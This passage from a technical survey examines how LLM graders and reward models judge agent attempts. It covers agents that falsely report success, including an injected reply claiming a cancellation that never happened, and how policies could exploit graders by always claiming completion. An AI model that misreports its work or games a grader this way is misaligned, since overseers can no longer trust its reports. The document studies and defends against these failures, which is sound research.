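Comparing false successes with honest failures is more informative. Both are failures, so a perfect outcome grader would give them the same verdict and have an AUROC of 0.5. A grader that treated the agent's claim as evidence would rate honest failures as more likely to be failures, and its AUROC would be well below 0.5. On tau2-bench, Advani's graders scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that in 70 to 82 percent of random pairs, they rated the honest failure as more likely to be a failure than the false success.

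AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a grader that correctly fails both attempts could still get a low value if it is slightly more certain about the one that admits failure. The measured differences were larger than that. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, the average suspicion score was 0.27 to 0.36 higher for attempts with honest-failure wording than for attempts with completion wording.

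This is good evidence that the graders' verdicts followed something other than the outcome, but it does not isolate the effect of the agent's claim. The range of 0.18 to 0.30 covers all five prompts, including the one without any of the agent's prose, so the attempts must differ in other ways that affected the verdicts. An agent that gives up may change fewer records or hand the customer to a person, and either could be visible in its tool calls. Isolating the claim's effect requires varying the claim while keeping the rest of the record the same. In the controlled experiments of *Gaming the Judge* (2026), changing the agent's narration alone raised graders' false-positive rates, and the defences tried often reduced recall.

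#### What the AppWorld results mean

Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write code to use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end, an agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database, and programmed tests check what it did, so the labels don't depend on the agent's wording. Advani kept only the two types of agent that sometimes admit failure, and left out attempts with no status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed attempts, 75.8 percent were false successes. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

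Three graders then judged 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the list of calls that the agent had made to the apps. Every attempt in this test had failed, so a perfect outcome grader would get an AUROC of 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.537, the best of the three, and Llama 3.3's 0.505 are both within chance variation of that value. Graders could get these scores by recognising every failure or by recognising none. Advani reports the 0.537 as a failure and contrasts it with 0.953 for a simple classifier, but that classifier learned to predict which failures the agent would report as successes, not whether the agent had succeeded.

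The low values are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 when it saw only the calls, 0.289 when it also saw the instruction, and 0.274 when the prompt added that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. GPT-4o started at 0.394 and rose to 0.537 with the same hint, while Llama 3.3 fell to 0.384.

These values do not show that a completion claim misled the graders, because the lists contained no message from the agent and apparently did not include the status it had written. The graders must have based their judgments on the calls themselves. Advani suggests that they took long and complex sequences as a sign of success. Alternatively, honest failures may have contained visible signs of trouble. Agents in that group often repeated a purchase call several times, or kept working after reporting that they were done. A grader can reasonably treat such retries as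 a sign of failure, but it will then be less likely to judge that an agent failed if the agent reads some data, changes nothing and stops.

### A classifier that reads the wording

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to separate false successes from real ones. The classifiers count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rarer ones, and combine the counts into a score. The most useful terms included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". The classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that did not appear in training, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

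A person monitoring an agent might review only the most suspicious tenth of its attempts. Advani reports that this review would find 72 percent of the false successes if a text classifier ranked the attempts, and 13 percent if the best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, ranked them. Half of the attempts the classifier flagged were false successes, compared with 58 percent of those the grader flagged.

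These figures come from different mixtures of attempts. The number of false successes found must equal the number of correct flags, so we can work out how common false successes were in each test:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} \approx 7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} \approx 45\%$$

When 45 percent of attempts are false successes, reviewing a tenth of the attempts can find at most 22 percent of the false successes, even with a perfect grader. If we convert the grader's error rates to the mixture with 7 percent false successes, it would find about 15 percent of them, and about 11 percent of its flags would be correct. After this correction, the classifier still has a large advantage, and the grader no longer appears more precise.

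The 72 percent is probably too high for new tasks. It is more consistent with the classifier's AUROC of 0.94, measured when training and test attempts came from the same tasks, than with its lower AUROC on unseen tasks. Completion phrases also partly reveal the label, because Advani selected false successes by those phrases but accepted real successes with any wording. Training on everything except the closing message still gave an AUROC of 0.924, so the classifier did not depend on the phrases alone. But that test apparently also used the same tasks for training and testing, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents often fail.

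The classifiers transferred poorly between domains. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a linear classifier improved to between 0.79 and 0.83, while a more flexible one fell to nearly 0.5.

The classifier takes about a millisecond per attempt, compared with about four seconds for a grader, so it can help choose which conversations a person should check. It would be a bad training reward because it doesn't measure the outcome, and a policy could learn to avoid its trigger phrases.

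### Reading the reply or checking every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares graders that see only the request and the final reply with graders that see every step. In a simulated support desk, an agent must look up the order, read the policy, check that the customer is eligible, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply. A scripted agent always does this correctly. Mohammadi then created faulty runs by making one change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. The resulting set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each faulty run paired with the correct run it came from.

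Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. When a grader based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the kind. These rates don't show that it could detect the faults, because it flagged the matching correct runs, whose text was identical, equally often. Its flags depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in three other scenarios, where the agent had to escalate the case.

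Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a grader flags minus the share of their correct counterparts it flags. The reply-only grader scored zero on these four kinds of fault. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, for a score of 1.

A second experiment varied what the grader was shown and what it was asked to do separately. The score was 0.69 when the grader was shown every step but asked only about the reply. When it was shown only the reply, telling it to check every step did not improve the score. The grader therefore needed to see the steps, and the right instructions made them more useful.

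However, the step-checking grader rarely checked the agent's claims. In one kind of fault, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply. One run ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the record. The grader went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences, the grader flagged one, an apology that promised a voucher, in all 8 cases, but flagged the other three in only 1 of their 42 cases. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

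Mohammadi also used the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent in 60 conversations. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking grader caught only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. The inserted stops ended with a holding message, whereas in the 7 real ones that the grader missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote an answer that read as if it had resolved the case. The numbers are small and the same model was both agent and grader, but the pattern suggests that even a grader given every step can miss a skipped action when the agent claims to have finished.

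These results come from one simulated desk and one fairly small model. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it was useless as a grader. Some graders can query the environment as well as read the record. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that querying raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.13 on average.

### Results with newer graders

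The graders tested by Advani and by Lù and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer graders on 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories, 32 percent of which were successes. Each grader received the goal, the agent's actions, a shortened version of its reasoning, and a text outline of the final page. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Kev-4B is a small model that returns a probability without writing out reasoning.

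| Grader | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 |

The limit of 70 percent precision no longer holds. Going by the percentages, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly passed about 6 of 200 failed attempts, GPT-5.6 with reasoning about 14, and Kev-4B about 43. But the newer graders also rejected many real successes. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed almost two thirds of them, and its AUROC was no better than Kev-4B's, so its high precision came from strictness. GPT-5.6 is both stricter than Kev-4B and a better grader. When Subramanian made Kev-4B strict enough to match GPT-5.6's precision, Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3 percent.

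The comparison with the 2025 results is only approximate, because the set of trajectories is smaller and the graders received different inputs. It also doesn't separate failures that the agent admitted from failures that it reported as successes. If false successes were rare, a grader could accept many of them and still have high precision overall, as long as it rejected nearly all of the admitted failures.

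*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using human verdicts on 931 attempts by phone agents in 68 Android apps. Accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 percent across six grading methods and five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the best graders used a simple prompt with 48 screenshots and none of the agent's reasoning.

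Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader can read that reasoning. When the grader had three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.8 percent and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged at 83.8 percent. An agent's account is often true, so it can help a grader that has few screenshots. But the reasoning could still mislead a grader whose average accuracy doesn't change, because it might lead the grader to pass more real successes and also more false ones.

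The two models also tended to make opposite errors. Among the attempts that at least four of five grading methods judged wrongly, GPT-5-mini rejected 30 real successes and passed 18 failures, while Qwen2.5-VL rejected 7 successes and passed 71 failures. Qwen most often overlooked a condition in the instruction, such as the requirement to choose the nearest car park, or accepted a partly finished task. These errors are more like the cereal case than the search filter case.

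The direction of a grader's errors may matter in training. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two graders that had the same accuracy, 88.8 percent. The best success rate on the easier tasks was 42.6 percent with the grader that had 93.7 percent precision and 39.9 percent with the one that had 80.2 percent precision. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so this is weak support for treating precision as the main measure.

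Subramanian's study also tests claims directly, but on answers to single questions instead of agent trajectories. The graders compared a correct answer with an incorrect one that included an added assertion in its own favour. The assertion reversed 0.4 percent of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts, 1.1 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 5.0 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5's. For Kev-4B, it reversed 9.8 percent when the model compared the two answers and 25.3 percent when it scored each one separately. Strong graders therefore seem able to ignore a bare assertion when they can work out the answer themselves or have a better answer for comparison. A trajectory grader usually has only one attempt to judge, and may be unable to check whether the refund reached the customer.

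## How to test whether a reward model relies on an indicator

A reward model that relies on an indicator does well on any test set where the indicator and the outcome agree, so a developer has to find or make attempts where they disagree. A practical procedure starts with the steps that take the least work. The developer lists the indicators in the input, finds which ones correlate with the score, edits them one at a time, builds a test set in which the indicators and the outcome vary independently, and finally trains a policy on the reward for a short time to see what the policy achieves.

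### Listing the indicators

The list of indicators should be based on the exact input the reward model receives, after any cropping or shortening. For a customer-service agent, it would include the closing message, the reasoning before each step, any status the agent writes to a database, and the length of the record. For a robot, it would include elapsed time and the usual order of arm movements. It helps to note how easily a policy could produce each indicator without doing the task, since the easiest to fake should be tested first.

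A list of phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" captures completion claims poorly, so treating the whole message as the indicator is safer. Removing the 30 most informative terms from Advani's text classifier lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, because the rest of the wording carried nearly the same information.

Software can propose indicators that people overlook. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model prefers one written answer to another. The explainer proposes a feature of the preferred answer, such as a friendlier tone. Another model adds this feature to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The feature passes if the reward rises after the first edit and falls after the second.

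On 300 new pairs of answers ranked by the reward model FsfairX, 48 percent of the best explainer's proposals passed, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Clumsy edits may explain some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of a score still needs testing.

The search produced six suspect features from 50 pairs scored by another reward model. They included padding, restating the user's details, more definite wording ("you should expect" instead of "you can expect"), and precise statements of uncertainty. A reader might want the last of these, so someone still has to decide whether a feature is only an indicator or part of what makes an answer good.

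### Finding which indicators the score follows

Existing data can narrow the list of possible indicators before anyone edits a record. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with that cue. It then checks whether the classifier gives the associated label to these examples more often than to a control group without the cue. A grader can be tested similarly by comparing its pass rates on failed attempts with and without a completion claim.

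If failures with a completion claim pass more often than failures without one, there is reason to suspect that the grader relies on the claim, but this isn't proof. Agents may claim completion more often when they have nearly finished, and the grader could be responding to that progress. Similar pass rates in both groups are reassuring only if there are enough failures with a claim.

For image inputs, developers can use saliency and occlusion maps, like those that highlighted Seaquest's score display. These maps show which parts of an image affect the reward model's output, but not whether that effect is harmful. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a large constant changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but can substantially change the policy's behavior.

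An input that appears faint on a gradient map can also be dangerous if a policy can push it far enough, as the policy that spun the arm in Reacher did with joint speed. Multiplying the gradient by the range of values a policy could reach gives a better idea of the risk than the gradient alone.

### Editing one thing at a time

The next step is to change the indicator while keeping the outcome fixed. Advani did this on a small scale with 50 honest failures from tau2-bench. GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message to confidently report success. In one case, the agent had said it couldn't process a refund and would transfer the customer to a person. The new message said the refund had gone through and would arrive within 3 to 5 business days.

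Two graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 attempts (24 percent) that had contained explicit failure wording. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 39 percent. Because the tool calls stayed the same, these changes are more direct evidence that claims sway graders than the AUROC comparisons between false successes and honest failures. A stronger test would add a control in which GPT-4o rewrites the message in the same style but still admits failure, since some of the changes might come from a more confident or professional tone.

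#### Measuring the change

When a reward model returns a number, a test can measure how much an edit changes the score as well as whether it changes which response is preferred. *DynaCF* (2026) edits surface features of the better of two responses, such as formatting or tone, and tracks the margin, which is the reward for the better response minus the reward for the worse one. It records how far the margin moves and whether it becomes negative. A negative margin means that the reward model now prefers the worse response. Both measures are useful because a large shift may leave the ranking unchanged, while a small one can reverse it if the margin was already narrow.

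*DynaCF* records the absolute size of the shift, so random variation also counts as sensitivity. An audit should average the signed shift over many attempts to show whether the indicator tends to raise the score. It should also leave out examples that nobody could edit properly. *DynaCF* gives these a sensitivity of zero, which would make untested examples look safe in an audit.

#### Edits that change too much

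A language model asked to change one feature often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, a feature that should not affect the reward. One of these reviews received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

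To solve this, the researchers rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the corrected review back so that it started with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right effect, zero. Over many reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one became increasingly wrong.

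The method assumes that the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and that their effect on the reward does not depend on the feature being tested. Completion claims could violate the first assumption. If a model writes longer messages when adding a claim than when removing one, the effect of length will not cancel out.

A bad measurement can make a harmless feature look like a serious bias. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a much larger effect of length when they simply compared long and short answers than when they used the double rewrite. They suggest that some reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. The double rewrite is the better method, and using it on 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

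#### Changing the outcome instead

The reverse edit keeps the indicator and changes the outcome. For example, a developer could leave "your refund has been processed" in place but remove the refund call and its result from the record. Mohammadi used edits of this kind in a simulated support desk.

Both edits are necessary because a grader that ignores the claim might also ignore the outcome. For example, a grader that passes every attempt would give the same verdict with or without the claim. If the score changes when only the claim changes, the claim influences the score in those attempts. This may be reasonable if the input contains no better evidence, in which case the fault is in the choice of input. If the score doesn't change, the result applies only to the wording and records tested, because a grader can catch one false sentence and miss another, as Mohammadi's did.

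### Building a crossed test

A crossed test contains successes and failures, each with and without the indicator, in numbers that the developer chooses. Suppose a grader judges 100 attempts of each kind and passes the following numbers:

| | With a completion claim | Without a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 96 | 60 |
| Failed attempts | 55 | 5 |

Comparing the rows shows that success raises the pass rate by 41 points when there is a claim and by 55 when there is none, an average of 48. Comparing the columns shows that the claim adds 36 points for successes and 50 for failures, an average of 43, so it affects the pass rate nearly as much as whether the agent did the task.

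The difference between the two averages always equals the gap between successes without a claim and failures with one, here 60 minus 55, or 5 points. This grader therefore treats an agent that succeeded without claiming success almost the same as one that failed but claimed it. If the four cells contain different attempts, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test can't determine whether the outcome or the claim matters more. But the claim's 43-point effect has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is clearly not due to chance.

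This grader would score well on an ordinary test set. Suppose successes and failures are equally common, and 90 percent of successes but only 10 percent of failures carry a claim. The grader then passes 92.4 percent of the successes (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60) and 10 percent of the failures (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5), so its accuracy is 91 percent. A grader that passed successes and failures at these same rates regardless of any claim would have the same accuracy.

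Once every attempt claims completion, the first grader passes 55 percent of failures, while the second still passes 10 percent. If a policy always claims completion and succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the first grader passes about 19 of the successes and 44 of the 80 failures, for a measured success rate of 63 percent.

Developers can fill the cells with edited records, natural ones, or both. Adding a claim to an attempt, or removing one, gives a cleaner comparison because the attempt stays the same, but natural false successes may be harder to detect. Mohammadi's grader, for example, detected most of the inserted early stops but fewer than half of the natural ones.

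If the claim has no effect, the result rules out only that indicator on that kind of task. A crossed test covers only the indicators that someone thought of, and crossing many at once is impractical. Five indicators, each present or absent, crossed with success or failure, make 64 cells, so 100 attempts per cell would require 6,400 attempts. It is more realistic to cross the most suspicious indicators one or two at a time.

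### Getting trustworthy outcome labels

All of these tests require the developer to know whether the agent actually did the task. The best evidence is often the state of the world after the attempt, which AppWorld's programmed tests check. If no stored record shows whether the agent succeeded, the developer can sometimes find out by running something, such as the software the agent was supposed to install.

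These checks can miss parts of the task. Advani cites an analysis in which Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that 27 to 78 percent of the successes reported on tau-bench breached procedure, such as by skipping a required policy check. If the instruction includes the procedure, these attempts should not all count as successes.

Experts can review tasks that programs can't check, but they sometimes disagree, as they did in AgentRewardBench. Reviewers should see the evidence from the environment but not the agent's claim, because the claim may influence their labels as well as the grader.

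The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose that in each cell of the crossed test, one label in ten is wrong for reasons unrelated to the claim or the grader's verdict. Then 10 percent of the cases in each success row are actually failures, and 10 percent in each failure row are actually successes. The measured effect of the outcome falls from 48 to 38 points while the effect of the claim stays at 43, so the claim appears to matter more than the outcome even though the grader has not changed.

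Labelling errors are worse when they correlate with the claim, because they can hide the grader's reliance on it. Suppose the grader passes 55 of the 100 failed attempts that claim success, and reviewers believe the claim in 20 of those 55. The reviewers label these 20 as successes, which leaves 80 labelled failures with a claim, of which the grader passes 35. Its measured false-positive rate on failures with a claim falls from 55 to 44 percent.

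If a programmed check rejects valid successes, a good grader that passes them will seem to have believed false claims, even though the agent's claims in those attempts are true. So it is worth having a person read a sample of the cases in which the grader and the check disagree.

The test also needs correct labels for the indicator. In Advani's sample of 200 closing messages, GPT-5's labels matched human labels 83.5 percent of the time, less often than labels from simple text patterns did. The pattern-based labels differed from the human labels in 17 cases, 11 of them messages that mixed claims with hedging. A crossed test could give mixed messages their own column.

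### Looking for the indicator inside the network

Researchers can also search a reward model's internal activity for features that respond to an indicator, then switch them off and see whether the scores change. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They ran both through each reward model and compared the internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features.

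Researchers chose the ten features that Markdown activated most strongly and consistently, then set them to zero while the reward model scored new answers. Most of the highest-ranked features were in the first few layers of the network. One responded to the asterisks that mark bold text.

To measure the effect, they used RM-Bench, which is a crossed test of correctness and presentation. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and the better formatting may belong to either answer or to neither. These are the average accuracies of six reward models:

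| | Correct answer has better formatting | Same formatting | Wrong answer has better formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

The original models were less accurate than guessing when the wrong answer was better formatted. Switching off the features made them more accurate then and less accurate when formatting favoured the correct answer, as we would expect if the features carried the bias. Accuracy hardly changed when the formatting was the same, so the models did not lose much of their ability to judge content. But the gap between the first and last columns narrowed only from 42 to 30 points, so other features must account for the rest of the reliance on presentation.

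It is important to test both pairs in which the wrong answer has better formatting and pairs in which the correct answer does. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers. For one reward model, this raised accuracy from 47.3 to 81.5 percent when the wrong answer had better formatting. Accuracy fell from 88.9 to 20.8 percent when the correct answer did, because the method had mostly replaced a preference for formatting with a preference against it.

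If an internal search finds a feature that responds to the indicator, and switching that feature off changes the scores as predicted, this is strong evidence that the reward model relies on the indicator. Without the second test, the feature might respond to the indicator but have no effect on the reward. Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the indicator, since the network may represent it in a form that the search doesn't detect. These experiments also concern written answers, so they do not establish that the same method would find a feature for completion claims in agent records.

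### Measuring the distance from a known reward

When the true reward is available, a developer can compare it directly with the learned one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for this. EPIC is designed for reward functions that score each step, and it ignores differences that can't affect the best policy.

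EPIC first adjusts each reward function $R$. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the adjusted reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the capital letters stand for randomly chosen states and actions. In words, we start with the reward for the step and add the discounted average reward for steps that begin where it ended. We then subtract the average reward for steps that begin where it started, and finally subtract the discounted average reward over all steps, which is a constant. This removes any term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, known as potential shaping. Shaping raises the reward for the step by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, for instance, but also lowers the average reward for steps from $s'$ by $\Phi(s')$, so the two effects cancel.

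The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so it does not change the distance.

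The choice of steps matters a great deal. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with a deliberately bad reward function called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than the real goal did. They compared Mirage with a reward model fitted to the true rewards, using steps from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

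| | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward model | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2, so the fitted model was nearly as good and Mirage was far worse. But Mirage appeared closer to the true reward when the steps came from the expert policy or the random policy alone, because neither often reached the bad spot. The mixture of the two reached it because the expert moves led around a wall and the random moves then led off course. A reward model that relies on an indicator will likewise have a small distance from the true reward if the chosen steps rarely include the indicator without the outcome.

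Another problem is that the averages in the first stage may include transitions that cannot occur in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate.

EPIC also requires a correct reward to compare against. Benchmarks with a programmed reward have one, but Michaud and colleagues note that people learn rewards precisely when they cannot write down the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards in such cases, since those that agree are more likely to be right. This doesn't help much in detecting reliance on an indicator, because models trained on similar data may all have learned the same indicator.

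### Training a policy briefly

The last step is to train a temporary policy on the reward and check its outcomes with a method not used in training. In the crossed example, suppose the policy succeeds half the time and claims completion in 90 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures. The grader passes 51 percent of its attempts. If training only teaches the policy to claim completion every time, the grader passes 76 percent, but the true success rate is still 50 percent. The developer is checking for this pattern, in which reward rises but outcomes don't improve.

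Such a rise shows that the policy can exploit the reward, but not which indicator it uses. To identify the indicator, the developer can read the highest-scoring failures and rescore them with the suspected indicator removed. Unlike a crossed test, this method can reveal an indicator that nobody listed.

If the outcomes are poor and the reward has not risen either, the policy may have failed to learn. The reward model is at fault if, as in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, it scores the bad policy above one known to be good.

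An agent can reach a good outcome even when its learned reward is wrong, so good outcomes are limited evidence that the reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A when it can, so the mistake only shows when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

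The crossed example has the same structure. Its grader gives the highest pass rate to successes with a claim, so a policy that can do the task scores best by doing it and claiming success. On tasks the policy can't do, a false claim passes 55 percent of the time, while an honest report of failure passes only 5 percent of the time. The trial should therefore include such tasks. Even then, a longer run or a more capable policy might find an exploit that a brief trial missed.

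## Choosing what the grader sees and what it must check

If a test shows that a grader relies on an indicator, the developer can often reduce the problem without retraining the grader. The simplest change is to remove the indicator from the grader's input. The developer can also keep the indicator but make the grader prioritize other evidence. The strongest option is to let the grader inspect the application after the attempt and check what the agent changed.

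### Removing the indicator

Researchers working with Atari games removed an indicator by painting out the score. For an agent that writes, the equivalent is to withhold its messages and reasoning from the grader. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does this by judging attempts only from a video of the screen.

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how removing information from the grader's input helps and harms. They trained an agent to operate desktop software, using a vision-language model as the only source of reward. They labelled a sample of attempts by hand, tested the grader with different inputs, and then trained a separate agent on the rewards from each version.

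| What the grader received | Precision | Recall | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with a vote | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

For the vote in the last row, the grader judged each attempt four times and passed it only if all four verdicts were favourable.

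These rates mean that for every 100 real successes in the sample, the grader that read the agent's responses passed about 75 successes and 94 failures. Without the responses, the grader passed 62 successes and 53 failures. Removing the responses therefore prevented about 41 false passes and lost 13 correct ones. With the vote, the grader passed 51 successes and 32 failures.

The trained agents improved at each step, even though their graders detected fewer successes each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives because a positive reward reinforces particular behaviour, while a negative one gives the policy little guidance. The evidence is modest, since repeated runs on the full benchmark varied by about one point. The total gain of 3.2 points is therefore more convincing than either gain of 1.6.

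Hiding the agent's messages from the grader lowers recall, partly because what the agent says is often true. In some tasks the final message is also part of the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to list the neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn. It opened the right page and extracted the names, but never gave the list to the user. A grader that cannot read the final message will miss this failure.

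Removing text from the grader's view also does little if the grader's errors have another cause. Deleting the closing message barely helped the customer-service graders that Advani tested. Graders that see none of an agent's own text can still be far too lenient.

### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied this leniency, which they call "agreement bias". They tested graders on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks, and used one to supervise a simulated robot. In the web and desktop tasks, the graders saw screenshots and the agent's actions, but not its own text.

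Andrade and colleagues' summary gives a failure-detection rate as low as 50 percent, but the weakest models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Lite detected 34 percent of failures, while GPT-5 detected 78 percent. The bias appeared even when the grader and the agent came from different model families, so using another company's model as the grader does not remove it.

In one kind of web task, the user asks for the cheapest product in a category with a certain attribute. The agent searches for the product by name, opens the first result and puts it in the cart, without filtering, sorting by price or checking out. The grader passes the attempt and justifies the verdict in its reasoning. Asking the grader to reason step by step did not solve the problem, because it often justified wrong verdicts this way.

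Majority voting did not solve the problem either. On failed web attempts, a single verdict had only a 48 percent chance of being correct. A majority vote returns the grader's most common answer, and for many of these attempts that answer was wrong. *ZeroGUI* instead requires a unanimous vote, so a single unfavourable verdict rejects an attempt. This rule rejects more failures than majority voting does, but also more successes.

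### Writing the requirements before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues noticed that grader models could often describe a good attempt but did not use this information when judging one. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model receives the instruction and the opening screenshot, and describes what doing the task properly would involve. In the second, it receives this description and the record of the attempt, then gives a verdict.

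Performance fell when the model wrote the description and the verdict in a single call instead of separate calls, because the model tended to fit the description to the attempt it was judging.

| Grader | Failures recognised, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 55% → 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 60% → 74% |
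| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 81% → 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, by 25 points in failure detection and 14 points in accuracy. GPT-5 gained less but had less room to improve. Almost every model became somewhat worse at recognising successes.

Some of this recall is lost because the benchmark and the grader define success differently. If the first search result happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's programmed check passes an agent that buys it without comparing prices. A grader that has written "compare the prices" as a requirement rejects the same attempt. The check judges the outcome correctly, though rewarding a lucky guess may teach the policy a bad habit. But the grader is rewarding the visible act of comparing prices, which is only an indicator of success, since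 an agent could sort the list by price and still buy the wrong product.

Andrade and colleagues also used the graders to supervise agents during tasks. On the web tasks, the grader reviewed the attempt when the agent tried to stop, and could send the agent back with feedback. The agent succeeded on 45 percent of tasks alone, 46 percent with an ordinary grader and 54 percent with the two-step grader. In the robot task, the grader could tell the robot to plan its next movements again. The robot succeeded in 24 percent of runs alone, 16 percent with the ordinary grader and 32 percent with the two-step grader, with 50 runs in each condition.

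Strict grading does little harm in this setting. The two-step grader wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4 percent of the web tasks, but the agent still finished successfully in 6.6 percent, and the rejection turned a success into a failure in only 0.8 percent. When the grader's score is a training reward, the policy has no chance to recover from a wrong rejection, and a good attempt receives a low score.

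### Giving screenshots priority over claims

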